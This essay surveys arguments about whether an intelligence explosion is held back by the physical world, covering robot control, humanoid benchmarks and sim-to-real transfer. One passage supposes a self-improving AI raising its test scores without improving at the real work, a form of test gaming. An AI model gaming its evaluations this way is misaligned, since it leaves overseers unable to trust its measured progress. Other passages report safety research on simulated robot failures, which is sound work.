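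In an interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet also objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on an unstated definition of intelligence. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) offer a definition that suits his view, the disposition to perform tasks successfully. An agent generally performs differently when its context changes, so they attribute this disposition to the agent and its context together. But that context can consist of other agents, language and technology, so a data centre with no body but plenty of research papers and programming tools would seem to qualify.

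Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when we average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that it is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next toss:

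P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is best for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule soon does about as well on that coin, and it also learns the bias of any other. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating. So one method can be far more general than another, even though none works in every imaginable world.

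Yudkowsky grants that the parts of the human brain that control movement may be too specialised to adapt to an octopus's body. But he says people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, or train a program to do it, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He also thinks the children prove little. Human children have always grown up among people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them, and this doesn't tell us whether an engineer could build one.

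His main reply is that an AI that needs some experience may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself.

Yudkowsky is right that Chollet's examples can't tell us how much experience an AI would need. But Go is an unusually easy case. Its rules fit in a short program, whereas nobody has a short program that contains the rules of a chip factory. Because of this, every game that AlphaGo Zero played inside a computer was a real game with a definite winner.

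### Practice on real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this difference would hold back an AI that improved itself inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Such an AI could keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they practise, but have nothing to practise on for most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Training an AI on this advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion, but isn't very good at playing it.

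A better learning method would get more out of each example, but Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no examples. An AI could make up its own practice problems, but it might not be able to tell whether they resembled the real ones. Even in programming, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on the SWE-bench test. Some information doesn't exist yet. For example, customers reveal what they want only by choosing between products they have been offered.

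Perhaps the AI could instead invent a very good way of learning on the job, then use it outside the data centre to pick up each skill quickly. Reed doubts that automated researchers could compare learning methods without a wide range of real problems to test them on. This seems the weakest step in the argument. People can learn to fly aeroplanes, even though human learning evolved before aeroplanes existed, so a method developed on some problems can work on very different ones. Reed could answer that human learning still evolved on a great variety of real problems.

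Even if Reed is right, most of the practice wouldn't need a body. An AI can negotiate by email and run a business through software. It would need customers, access to private data and a lot of time, but it would need robots only for manual work. Reed also makes an exception for programming, where the text that people leave behind is the work itself. Much AI research is programming, so the exception covers a large part of the software loop. On Reed's account, an AI would probably become extremely good at programming and similar work first, and at most other things only later, as companies put it to use.

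### Experiments that can't be hurried

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) consider an AI that has to set up a laboratory before it can move to faster hardware. More intelligence won't speed up every experiment, because some natural processes take time. But Loosemore and Goertzel think that many experiments are slow only because of how people do them. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from several tiny experiments done at once.

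They argue that more scientists would find quicker ways to experiment. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If research had already reached the maximum speed of physical experiments, it would have done so just as it ran short of scientists, which would be a strange coincidence.

The argument makes it likely that some speed-up is possible, but not that it would be large. Loosemore and Goertzel want research to go 100 to 1,000 times as fast, and a laboratory could be working well below the speed nature allows and still have room to go only three times as fast. They admit that some crucial experiments may be impossible to split into shorter ones, and that nobody can know this in advance. AI companies today complain of shortages of both talent and chips for experiments.

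Their case also depends more on hardware than Forethought's does. They expect faster hardware to be the quickest route to greater intelligence, and they fall back on it if software proves too complicated to improve. They would even count a climb that took a century as an explosion of sorts, whereas the objection is to the claim of a much faster rise.

### Mathematics and software without a body

The claim about learning has been tested fairly directly since Chollet wrote. Binder notes that by August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI had also become so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted exports of one model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. None of this required a body, so an AI can evidently get very far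 in abstract reasoning without one.

These systems learned from text written by people with bodies, and the knowledge in that text came from centuries of handling things. A defender of Chollet could cite this in reply, but it supports the other side. If an AI can learn from people's physical experience by reading about it, it doesn't need its own, at least for this kind of work.

Mathematics and programming are also the easiest subjects for an AI to practice, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds and the AI can try again as often as needed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.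 The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the general point that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability. An AI's mathematical proofs don't show that it can tell from a machine's noise that the machine is about to fail, judge how tightly to turn a screw, keep a large construction project going when a supplier goes bankrupt, train an apprentice, or discover a property of a material that nobody has written about. A chip factory depends on abilities like these every day. An AI without them can direct people who have them, but it can't multiply those people's abilities a millionfold by running more copies of a program.

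### The speed of organisations

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change.

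The economy fits their view so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which tracks 12 signs of explosive growth with monthly updates, finds no decisive evidence that such growth has begun. Binder doubts that slow adoption matters much in the long run, because a few years' delay is small compared with our uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work. Binder also argues that any country that refused robots would fall behind one that accepted them.

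An intelligence explosion could still get well under way inside a few companies while hospitals and factories carried on much as before. Organisations matter more once AI depends on people to act for it. Before a factory changes its production line, for example, a manager has to approve the change, a safety inspector has to agree, and the workers have to be willing to take instructions from a machine. A chip manufacturer could easily take longer to accept an AI's plan than the AI took to write it.

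## Why is skill in software hard to turn into skill in a robot body?

Premise 4 of the objection is that competence in the physical world is hard to get. Its supporters often cite Moravec's paradox, which is that computers do well at many things people find hard and badly at things people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at marking every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

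Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent a billion years getting better at sensing and moving, so we do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed it seems hard only because we are still bad at it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes all this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks like soccer, which Narayanan counts as easy for people and hard for AI, and tasks like searching the web, where the reverse is true. They rarely mention the thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Ignoring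 those tasks makes the paradox seem true.

Narayanan also gives computer vision as a historical counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until the neural network breakthrough of about 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly.

One reader replied that the real contrast is between abstractions and physical things. A chess position fits in 32 bytes, at four bits for each of the 64 squares, but even exabytes couldn't fully describe a flower. This is a better explanation than the evolutionary one, although a robot needs very little of that information to pick a flower.

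Narayanan argues convincingly that we can't use the paradox to predict when machines will acquire a skill. But premise 4 can hold without a general law if specific obstacles make physical skill hard to acquire, and several do.

### Twenty milliseconds

The controller of a humanoid robot typically reads its sensors and sends new commands to the motors about 50 times a second, so it has 20 milliseconds for each calculation. It has to be this fast mainly to keep the robot balanced. A standing robot is like a pole balanced on its end, and the further it leans, the faster it tips. If nothing corrects a small lean, it grows like this:

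θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g/l))

Here θ₀ is the lean at the start, t is the time in seconds, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and l is the height of the robot's centre of mass above its ankles. The function cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially. If l is 0.7 metres, a lean of one degree grows by only 0.3% in 20 milliseconds and by 7% in a tenth of a second. After one second, which a chatbot can easily take to start its answer, the lean has reached about 21 degrees and the robot is falling over.

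Even a controller that calculates quickly may be working with old information. A camera needs time to record and send an image, a program needs time to interpret it, and a motor needs time to build up force. If these delays add up to a tenth of a second, a tennis ball moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, so the controller has to aim for where the ball will be. It also has to allow for commands it has sent that haven't yet taken effect. Otherwise it corrects the same error twice, overshoots, and can make the robot shake.

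### Contact, data and breakages

A robot arm moving through empty air is fairly easy to predict, but when it touches something, the forces change abruptly. Pressing on a stiff surface is roughly like compressing a stiff spring, so the force is the stiffness multiplied by the distance compressed. At a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre changes the force by 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. Friction is also hard to predict, because it depends on dust, moisture and wear. So is the behaviour of cloth, which changes shape wherever the robot touches it.

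Some contacts are too short for a robot to correct its movement during them. A tennis ball stays on the strings for only about five milliseconds and has usually left the racket before the controller can send another command, so the racket's speed and angle must be right when the ball arrives.

Another obstacle is the shortage of recorded movement. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes several attempts to overcome it. Google ran an "arm farm", where robot arms practised tasks around the clock, but has since closed it. Other researchers have had people do tasks with robot grippers or operate robots by remote control.

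Training robots by remote control works well for individual tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains the usual method, in which someone operates the robot through the same task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The designer had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Even specialists, then, can overestimate how hard a physical task is. However, hundreds of demonstrations per task would be a lot of work for a factory with thousands of tasks.

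Learning by trial and error is harder with a robot than with a program. A language model can get a million mathematics problems wrong and waste only computing time. A robot that falls may break a gear, and somebody has to stand it up and reset everything before it can try again. This also slows research on better robot learning methods. As Inference Magazine points out, an automated AI researcher can test an improvement to AI research entirely on computers, but has to check an improvement to robot learning on real machines.

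### Motors, batteries and hands

Even a perfect controller can't make a motor stronger. To hold a 2-kilogram object at the end of a horizontal arm 0.6 metres long, a shoulder motor must supply a torque (turning force) of 2 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 12 newton-metres, plus enough to hold up the arm itself. A stronger elbow motor would weigh more, so the shoulder would need a stronger motor too, and the legs would have to carry both.

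According to Inference Magazine, electric motors also produce little torque for their weight, react slowly, and work badly at small sizes, which is a particular problem in fingers. A motor holding a load in place does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it uses becomes heat.

Batteries involve a similar compromise. A battery that stores 400 watt-hours can run a robot that uses 200 watts for two hours. Adding a second battery less than doubles the time, because the robot has to carry the extra weight. The compromise matters much less in a factory, where a robot that stays in one place can plug into the wall.

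Hands are probably the weakest part of a robot's body. Inference Magazine quotes a comparison of human and robot hands from Construction Physics. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could lift 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand only 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by a few nanometres. One robot hand in the comparison has 17 touch sensors, and another, made by Unitree, has 94. But we can't tell from a sensor count which jobs a hand can do, since robots with no force sensing at all managed the key and peanut butter tasks.

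Britain's research agency ARIA is funding work on better robot parts, including artificial muscles, a pressure-sensitive skin and magnets that could replace gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and designs, but Inference Magazine argues that simulation can't fully replace testing how a material holds up after a month of hard use. The objection is therefore quite strong for robot bodies, because much better hands require new hardware, and developing it requires physical experiments.

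A reader of the article disagreed that robots would hold back a very intelligent AI for long. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours, the reader argued, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well would hardly count as the result of an intelligence explosion. This suggests a practical way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its controller. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, its body is already good enough for that job. If the person fails, the body isn't necessarily the problem, because a remote operator also has to cope with delays and a limited view.

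### How a robot follows an instruction

Most general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. The model divides each image into small patches and converts the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A neural network combines these with the current positions of the robot's joints and calculates a short series of target positions for the arms and hands. The robot moves to some of them, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

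The network learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what the operator did next. Many of these models start from a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. That training lets them recognise a mug that never appeared in a demonstration, but it helps much less with how hard to grip it.

Many humanoids combine two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into low-level commands. In an earlier version from Google DeepMind (2025), the reasoning model could look up information with Google Search, then send the other model a plain-language instruction for each step. A humanoid usually also needs a separate, very fast controller to keep its balance.

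Larger models tend to reason better but take longer to answer. A robot can wait several seconds for a plan to tidy a room, but it can't wait that long to recover from a stumble. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its reasoning model is off by 0.96 seconds on average when picking out the right moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. That may be good enough for a slow pour, but it is nearly 50 times as long as one step of a balance controller.

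Anthropic found that language models' success with robots depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but when they supervised an already trained controller, they could complete real tasks that involved moving around and handling objects.

Handling objects is still difficult for specialised models too. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own results for the model, which was released in July 2026. A humanoid called Apollo unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. Unscrewing is probably easier because a bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread. Apollo tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%.

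### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task type, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster.

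The company also tried the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid, made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A reasoning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

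This is good evidence that a humanoid can do useful factory work without a person controlling it. But the job was favourable, because metal brackets keep their shape and the robot repeated one well-defined task. Extra training also helped. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training had improved performance significantly, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

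The 96% is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. Succeeding 960 times out of 1,000 is much stronger evidence of a 96% success rate than succeeding 24 times out of 25. It also matters what counts as a success. If the figure refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

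### Language models and a simulated humanoid

Language models not built for robots can now do some of the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models on ten household and light industrial tasks, giving them control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

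| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score, with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. Every model reliably walked the robot to its destination. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A shirt has no fixed shape, unlike piano keys, which stay in place and move in only one direction.

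The simulation made the tasks easier in several ways. A fall or a dropped plate did no real damage, gears didn't wear out, and motors didn't overheat. Most objects stayed put until the robot moved them, so the tasks rarely required quick reactions. The models also worked by writing and running code, which can respond much faster than the model that wrote it.

Results from a real robot are also encouraging, although they come from a company's test of its own set-up. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder object-selection test when it guided the movements directly from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier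 test. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the system for the model's slow responses.

*Robot-Use Agents* attributes that slowness to the time the model spends thinking and the speed of the internet connection. Its author expects engineers to overcome both. In a simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model averaged 32.5 minutes on instruction-following tasks, and 58 minutes when it got no feedback on how far its movements had missed. The four language models in that test followed instructions and judged positions better than a specialised robot policy, but all of them did worse than the policy at physical work such as opening doors and pouring.

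The gap between skill in software and skill in a robot body may be closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies across many benchmarks. By late November, language models held the top two places, ahead of every system built for robots. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

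Three months is a short time to predict a trend from, and robotics has a poor record with predictions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analyst who predicted in 1983 that there would be a real market for personal robots within ten years, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But those forecasts were about products for the home, which also have to be cheap and safe. The recent benchmark gains reflect the measured performance of real and simulated robots, and they make premise 4 look weaker than it did even in the summer of 2026.

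### Knowing, designing and performing

Someone on an internet forum once argued that AI had never shown it could learn anything "the hard way", as people learn to drive, knit or play a sport. Someone else replied that robots had already learned to move by trying different motor signals until something worked. But a robot that learns this way doesn't study the physics of movement or find out how to build a better motor.

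Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different abilities. Knowing about a skill means being able to describe it, such as by explaining how to hit a backhand. Designing a controller means producing a program that can perform the skill, perhaps by building a simulation, choosing what to reward and running the training. Performing the skill means sending the right commands to the motors in time. A small network can be very good at keeping a robot upright without being able to describe how to walk.

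Knowledge often fails to carry over into performance. In the test that 新智元 describes, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models almost always behaved safely when they read about everyday situations and answered in text. When they controlled a robot in simulations of the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

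Designing controllers is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. An AI that needs a robot to replace pumps in a chip factory can write and train a controller for it, as people do now, instead of controlling every finger itself. Models have started to do this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 4 Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole in a board.

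A finished controller is much easier to share than human skill. Every new technician has to practise, but a company can copy a controller to thousands of identical robots in minutes. Moving it to a different body takes more work, although The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine within a few hours. A physical skill could therefore take a long time to develop but then spread quickly. Testing on real machines is the slow part, and the amount an AI needs depends largely on how closely its simulator matches the robot.

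## How does a skill learned in simulation reach a real robot?

A robot can get far more practice in simulation than in the real world. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) had 16,384 simulated copies of a humanoid practise movements recorded from people. Even if each copy ran no faster than a real robot, together they would get almost two years of practice in an hour.

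The practice helps only if the skill survives on a real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the ways a simulator differs from the world from the loss of performance that results, the sim-to-real gap. For a policy π, the gap is:

gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting slightly less. Every simulator has errors, but the gap can still be small if the policy copes with them. Small errors can also cause a large gap, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward in the simulator. If a simulated foot grips the floor a little too well, the policy may learn to walk in a way that depends on that grip.

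### Where simulators go wrong

In most simulators, a motor produces the requested force instantly. A real motor takes time to build up force, its gears have some play in them, and it weakens as the battery's voltage drops. Manufacturers also build filters and safety limits into the motor's electronics and usually don't let customers inspect them, so an engineer may not know exactly what happens between the policy's command and the joint's movement.

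Contact is also hard to simulate accurately because, to run quickly, a simulator replaces two touching surfaces with a few points and a simple friction rule. These shortcuts can create forces that don't exist in reality, or make a grip look secure when the real object would slip.

Simulated sensor readings are cleaner than real ones. Engineers often add random noise of a fixed size, but a real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects, and its errors grow with distance. Messages inside a simulated robot also arrive almost perfectly, while on a real robot they can arrive late or not at all. A policy trained without delays will respond to a position the robot has already left.

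The real robot also changes. Its gears wear and its motors behave differently when they are hot, so a simulator that matched the robot at first may not match it months later.

### Measuring the robot

The obvious remedy is to measure the robot and correct the simulator, which engineers call system identification. They send the real robot a series of commands, record how it moves, and replay the same commands in simulation. Then they adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays to reduce the average squared difference between the two movements:

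error = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

Here s is the state of the robot, such as the angles of its joints, and T is the number of moments compared.

Different simulator settings can fit the same recording. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table with a force of 10 newtons, and the block accelerates at about 2 metres per second squared. The block could weigh 2 kilograms and have a friction coefficient of 0.3, or weigh 2.5 kilograms and have a coefficient of 0.2. A second push at 20 newtons would distinguish the two, because the lighter block would accelerate at about 7.1 metres per second squared and the heavier one at about 6.0. The choice of test movements therefore matters as much as their number.

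Engineers can also make the robot easier to simulate. Simulated depth images match real ones more closely than simulated colour photographs do, because the simulator doesn't have to get the lighting right. Slow movements also transfer more reliably, because small errors in the motor model matter less, but a tennis robot has to move fast.

### Domain randomisation

Measurement always leaves some uncertainty. In domain randomisation, engineers accept this and vary the simulator's physics during training, so that the policy learns to cope with many slightly different worlds. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average:

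maximise over π: E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ (xi) is one complete set of physics settings, such as friction, masses and delay. The distribution p determines how often the simulator draws each set, J_ξ(π) is the reward the policy π earns under that set, and E is the average over all draws. The humanoid in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* trained this way, with varied physics and added sensor noise for both the robot and the ball.

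Training a robot to cope with varied conditions makes it cautious. Suppose a robot can run safely at up to 5μ metres per second, where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor. It earns a reward equal to its speed if it stays upright and −5 if it falls. It can't measure the friction, so it has to use the same speed on every floor.

| Friction in training | Best speed (m/s) | On a real floor with friction 0.7 |
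|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 4 | Falls |
| Anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 | 3 | Runs safely |
| Anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 | 1 | Runs safely, but could go 3.5 times as fast |

In the last row, a robot running at 2 metres per second would fall on the quarter of floors with friction below 0.4. Its average reward would be 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25, so it does better by moving at 1 metre per second. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes the same drawback in real controllers, which often become too cautious.

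Domain randomisation also fails if the real world lies outside the range of what the simulator can produce. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this happens in many problems. For example, if a simulator leaves out the drag of a cable, varying mass or friction will not reproduce it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) cites work on a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough. The skill transferred only after engineers had improved the motor model and randomised just the remaining uncertainty.

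### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early success with randomisation, in which OpenAI trained a five-fingered Shadow hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hard part was turning them with one hand without dropping the cube.

The team first corrected the simulated hand by adding the tendons that make the two outer joints of a finger bend together. It then started training in a single fixed simulation and had the program automatically widen each random range whenever the policy did well near the edge of that range. This avoided starting with wide ranges, where an untrained policy may fail so often that it gets almost no reward to learn from.

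The team compared methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one random orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations.

| How the team set the random ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
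| Automatically, with the longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with manually set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the automatic one below it, but much worse on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking for this with the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 when simulation predicts the real results perfectly and near 0 when it doesn't predict them at all. For the seven policies OpenAI tried on the robot hand, the correlation is about 0.69, which makes the simulator useful for discarding bad policies but unreliable for choosing between good ones. The figure is rough because each policy had only ten real trials.

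The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for vision. The team trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from computer-generated pictures. Without randomised lighting and materials, its average error was 4 degrees on generated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, which is no better than a random guess (about 126 degrees on average). With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on generated pictures and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

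The hand solved a fully scrambled cube in only about one attempt in five. It worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion capture system that tracked its fingertips, and in most experiments sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. A policy from OpenAI's earlier project also did much worse after the team changed the hand and its surroundings, averaging 4.0 successes with the block, down from 18.8.

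### Training with information the robot won't have

The runner in the friction example was cautious because it couldn't tell one floor from another. If it could recognise the friction from its first step and adjust, it would average 3 metres per second instead of 1 over the widest range. OpenAI's policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it used its first moves to adapt to the particular hand and cube.

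Engineers can teach this kind of adaptation more directly, because a simulator contains the exact value of everything it simulates, including the friction under each foot. They call these values privileged information because the real robot can't access them.

One method trains a teacher policy that receives the true state of the simulation and so learns quickly. A second policy, the student, receives only what real sensors would report, together with a short history, and learns to copy the teacher's actions. For example, the teacher slows down on a slippery floor because it receives the friction value. The student doesn't receive that value, so it has to learn which pattern of slipping feet goes with slowing down. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a humanoid that learned to walk outdoors from this kind of teacher.

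The other method gives the information to a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than the critic estimated. Only the policy runs on the robot, so the critic can use any information available in the simulator.

Neither method makes the simulated sensors more realistic. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) notes that a student's camera or force readings can still differ between simulation and reality, and that transfer remains difficult when parts must fit to within a fraction of a millimetre.

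### Learned motor models

If the motors are the least accurate part of a simulator, engineers can model them with a neural network and keep the standard equations for the rest. Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced this approach in 2019 for a four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. They trained a network on torque sensor measurements to predict a joint's torque from its recent positions and commands. The real robot could walk and get up after a fall using policies trained with this model, without further practice.

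In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a much less predictable machine, a four-jointed arm called PAMY2. Air-filled artificial muscles move each joint by pulling on tendons. The muscles' response depends on what they did just before, and the friction between the tendons and the arm changes with the arm's pose. The arm also has no torque sensors.

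The team got round this by using positions. It recorded 2,500 random movements of two seconds each, about 1.4 hours in all. The network predicted a torque, a standard simulator calculated where that torque would move the arm in the next two milliseconds, and training adjusted the network until the calculated position matched the recorded one. For a single joint, the relation between the two errors is:

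position error = Δt² · (torque error) / I

Here Δt is the time step and I is the joint's inertia, its resistance to being turned. The same torque error moves a light joint further than a heavy one, and in a whole arm the errors of different joints can add up or cancel. Training on positions accounts for both effects.

The policies then learned three tasks in simulation, including table tennis. On the real arm, the table tennis policy returned 96 of 100 balls from a launcher. It returned 75 when the team trained the motor network to match calculated torques instead of positions. With a weaker penalty on abrupt commands it returned 54, probably because jerky movements were unlike the smooth ones in the recordings. A conventional model with 37 measured parameters reproduced the arm's movements much less accurately than the motor network did.

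Schneider and colleagues matched the success rate of an earlier group that had spent many hours training the same arm on the real hardware with virtual balls. For the simplest task, moving the arm to a given position, 33 minutes of recordings were enough. These results are strong evidence that a good motor model can replace most physical practice, but the test was narrow. The launcher settings never changed, and during training the simulator replayed 100 recorded ball flights up to the moment of impact, so it didn't have to predict how a ball approaches.

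In another task, the arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. It sometimes failed because the string wrapped around the arm, which couldn't happen in the simulator. The tendons also stretched and the 3D-printed parts bent slightly over time, so the team regularly had to record new data and retrain the motor model.

### Corrections after the first attempt

Engineers can also let the robot try the task, see where the simulator's predictions were wrong, and train it again. A well-known example is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. Its developers recorded real flights, modelled the errors in the simulator's predictions, and added those errors to the simulation for a final round of training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022, and its developers published the results in 2023. The approach suits drones because they touch only air, although air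 is hard to model at racing speed.

ASAP, a 2025 method from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, uses a real humanoid's movements to correct the simulator. A policy first learns a movement in simulation, such as an athlete's jump, and then attempts it on a real Unitree G1. A second network learns how to change each command so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The policy trains again with this network inside the simulator, then runs on the real robot without it, because the correction is only needed in simulation. After the second round, the G1 followed the recorded movements more closely. But the real robot has to attempt the movement before the simulator has been corrected, when it is most likely to damage itself.

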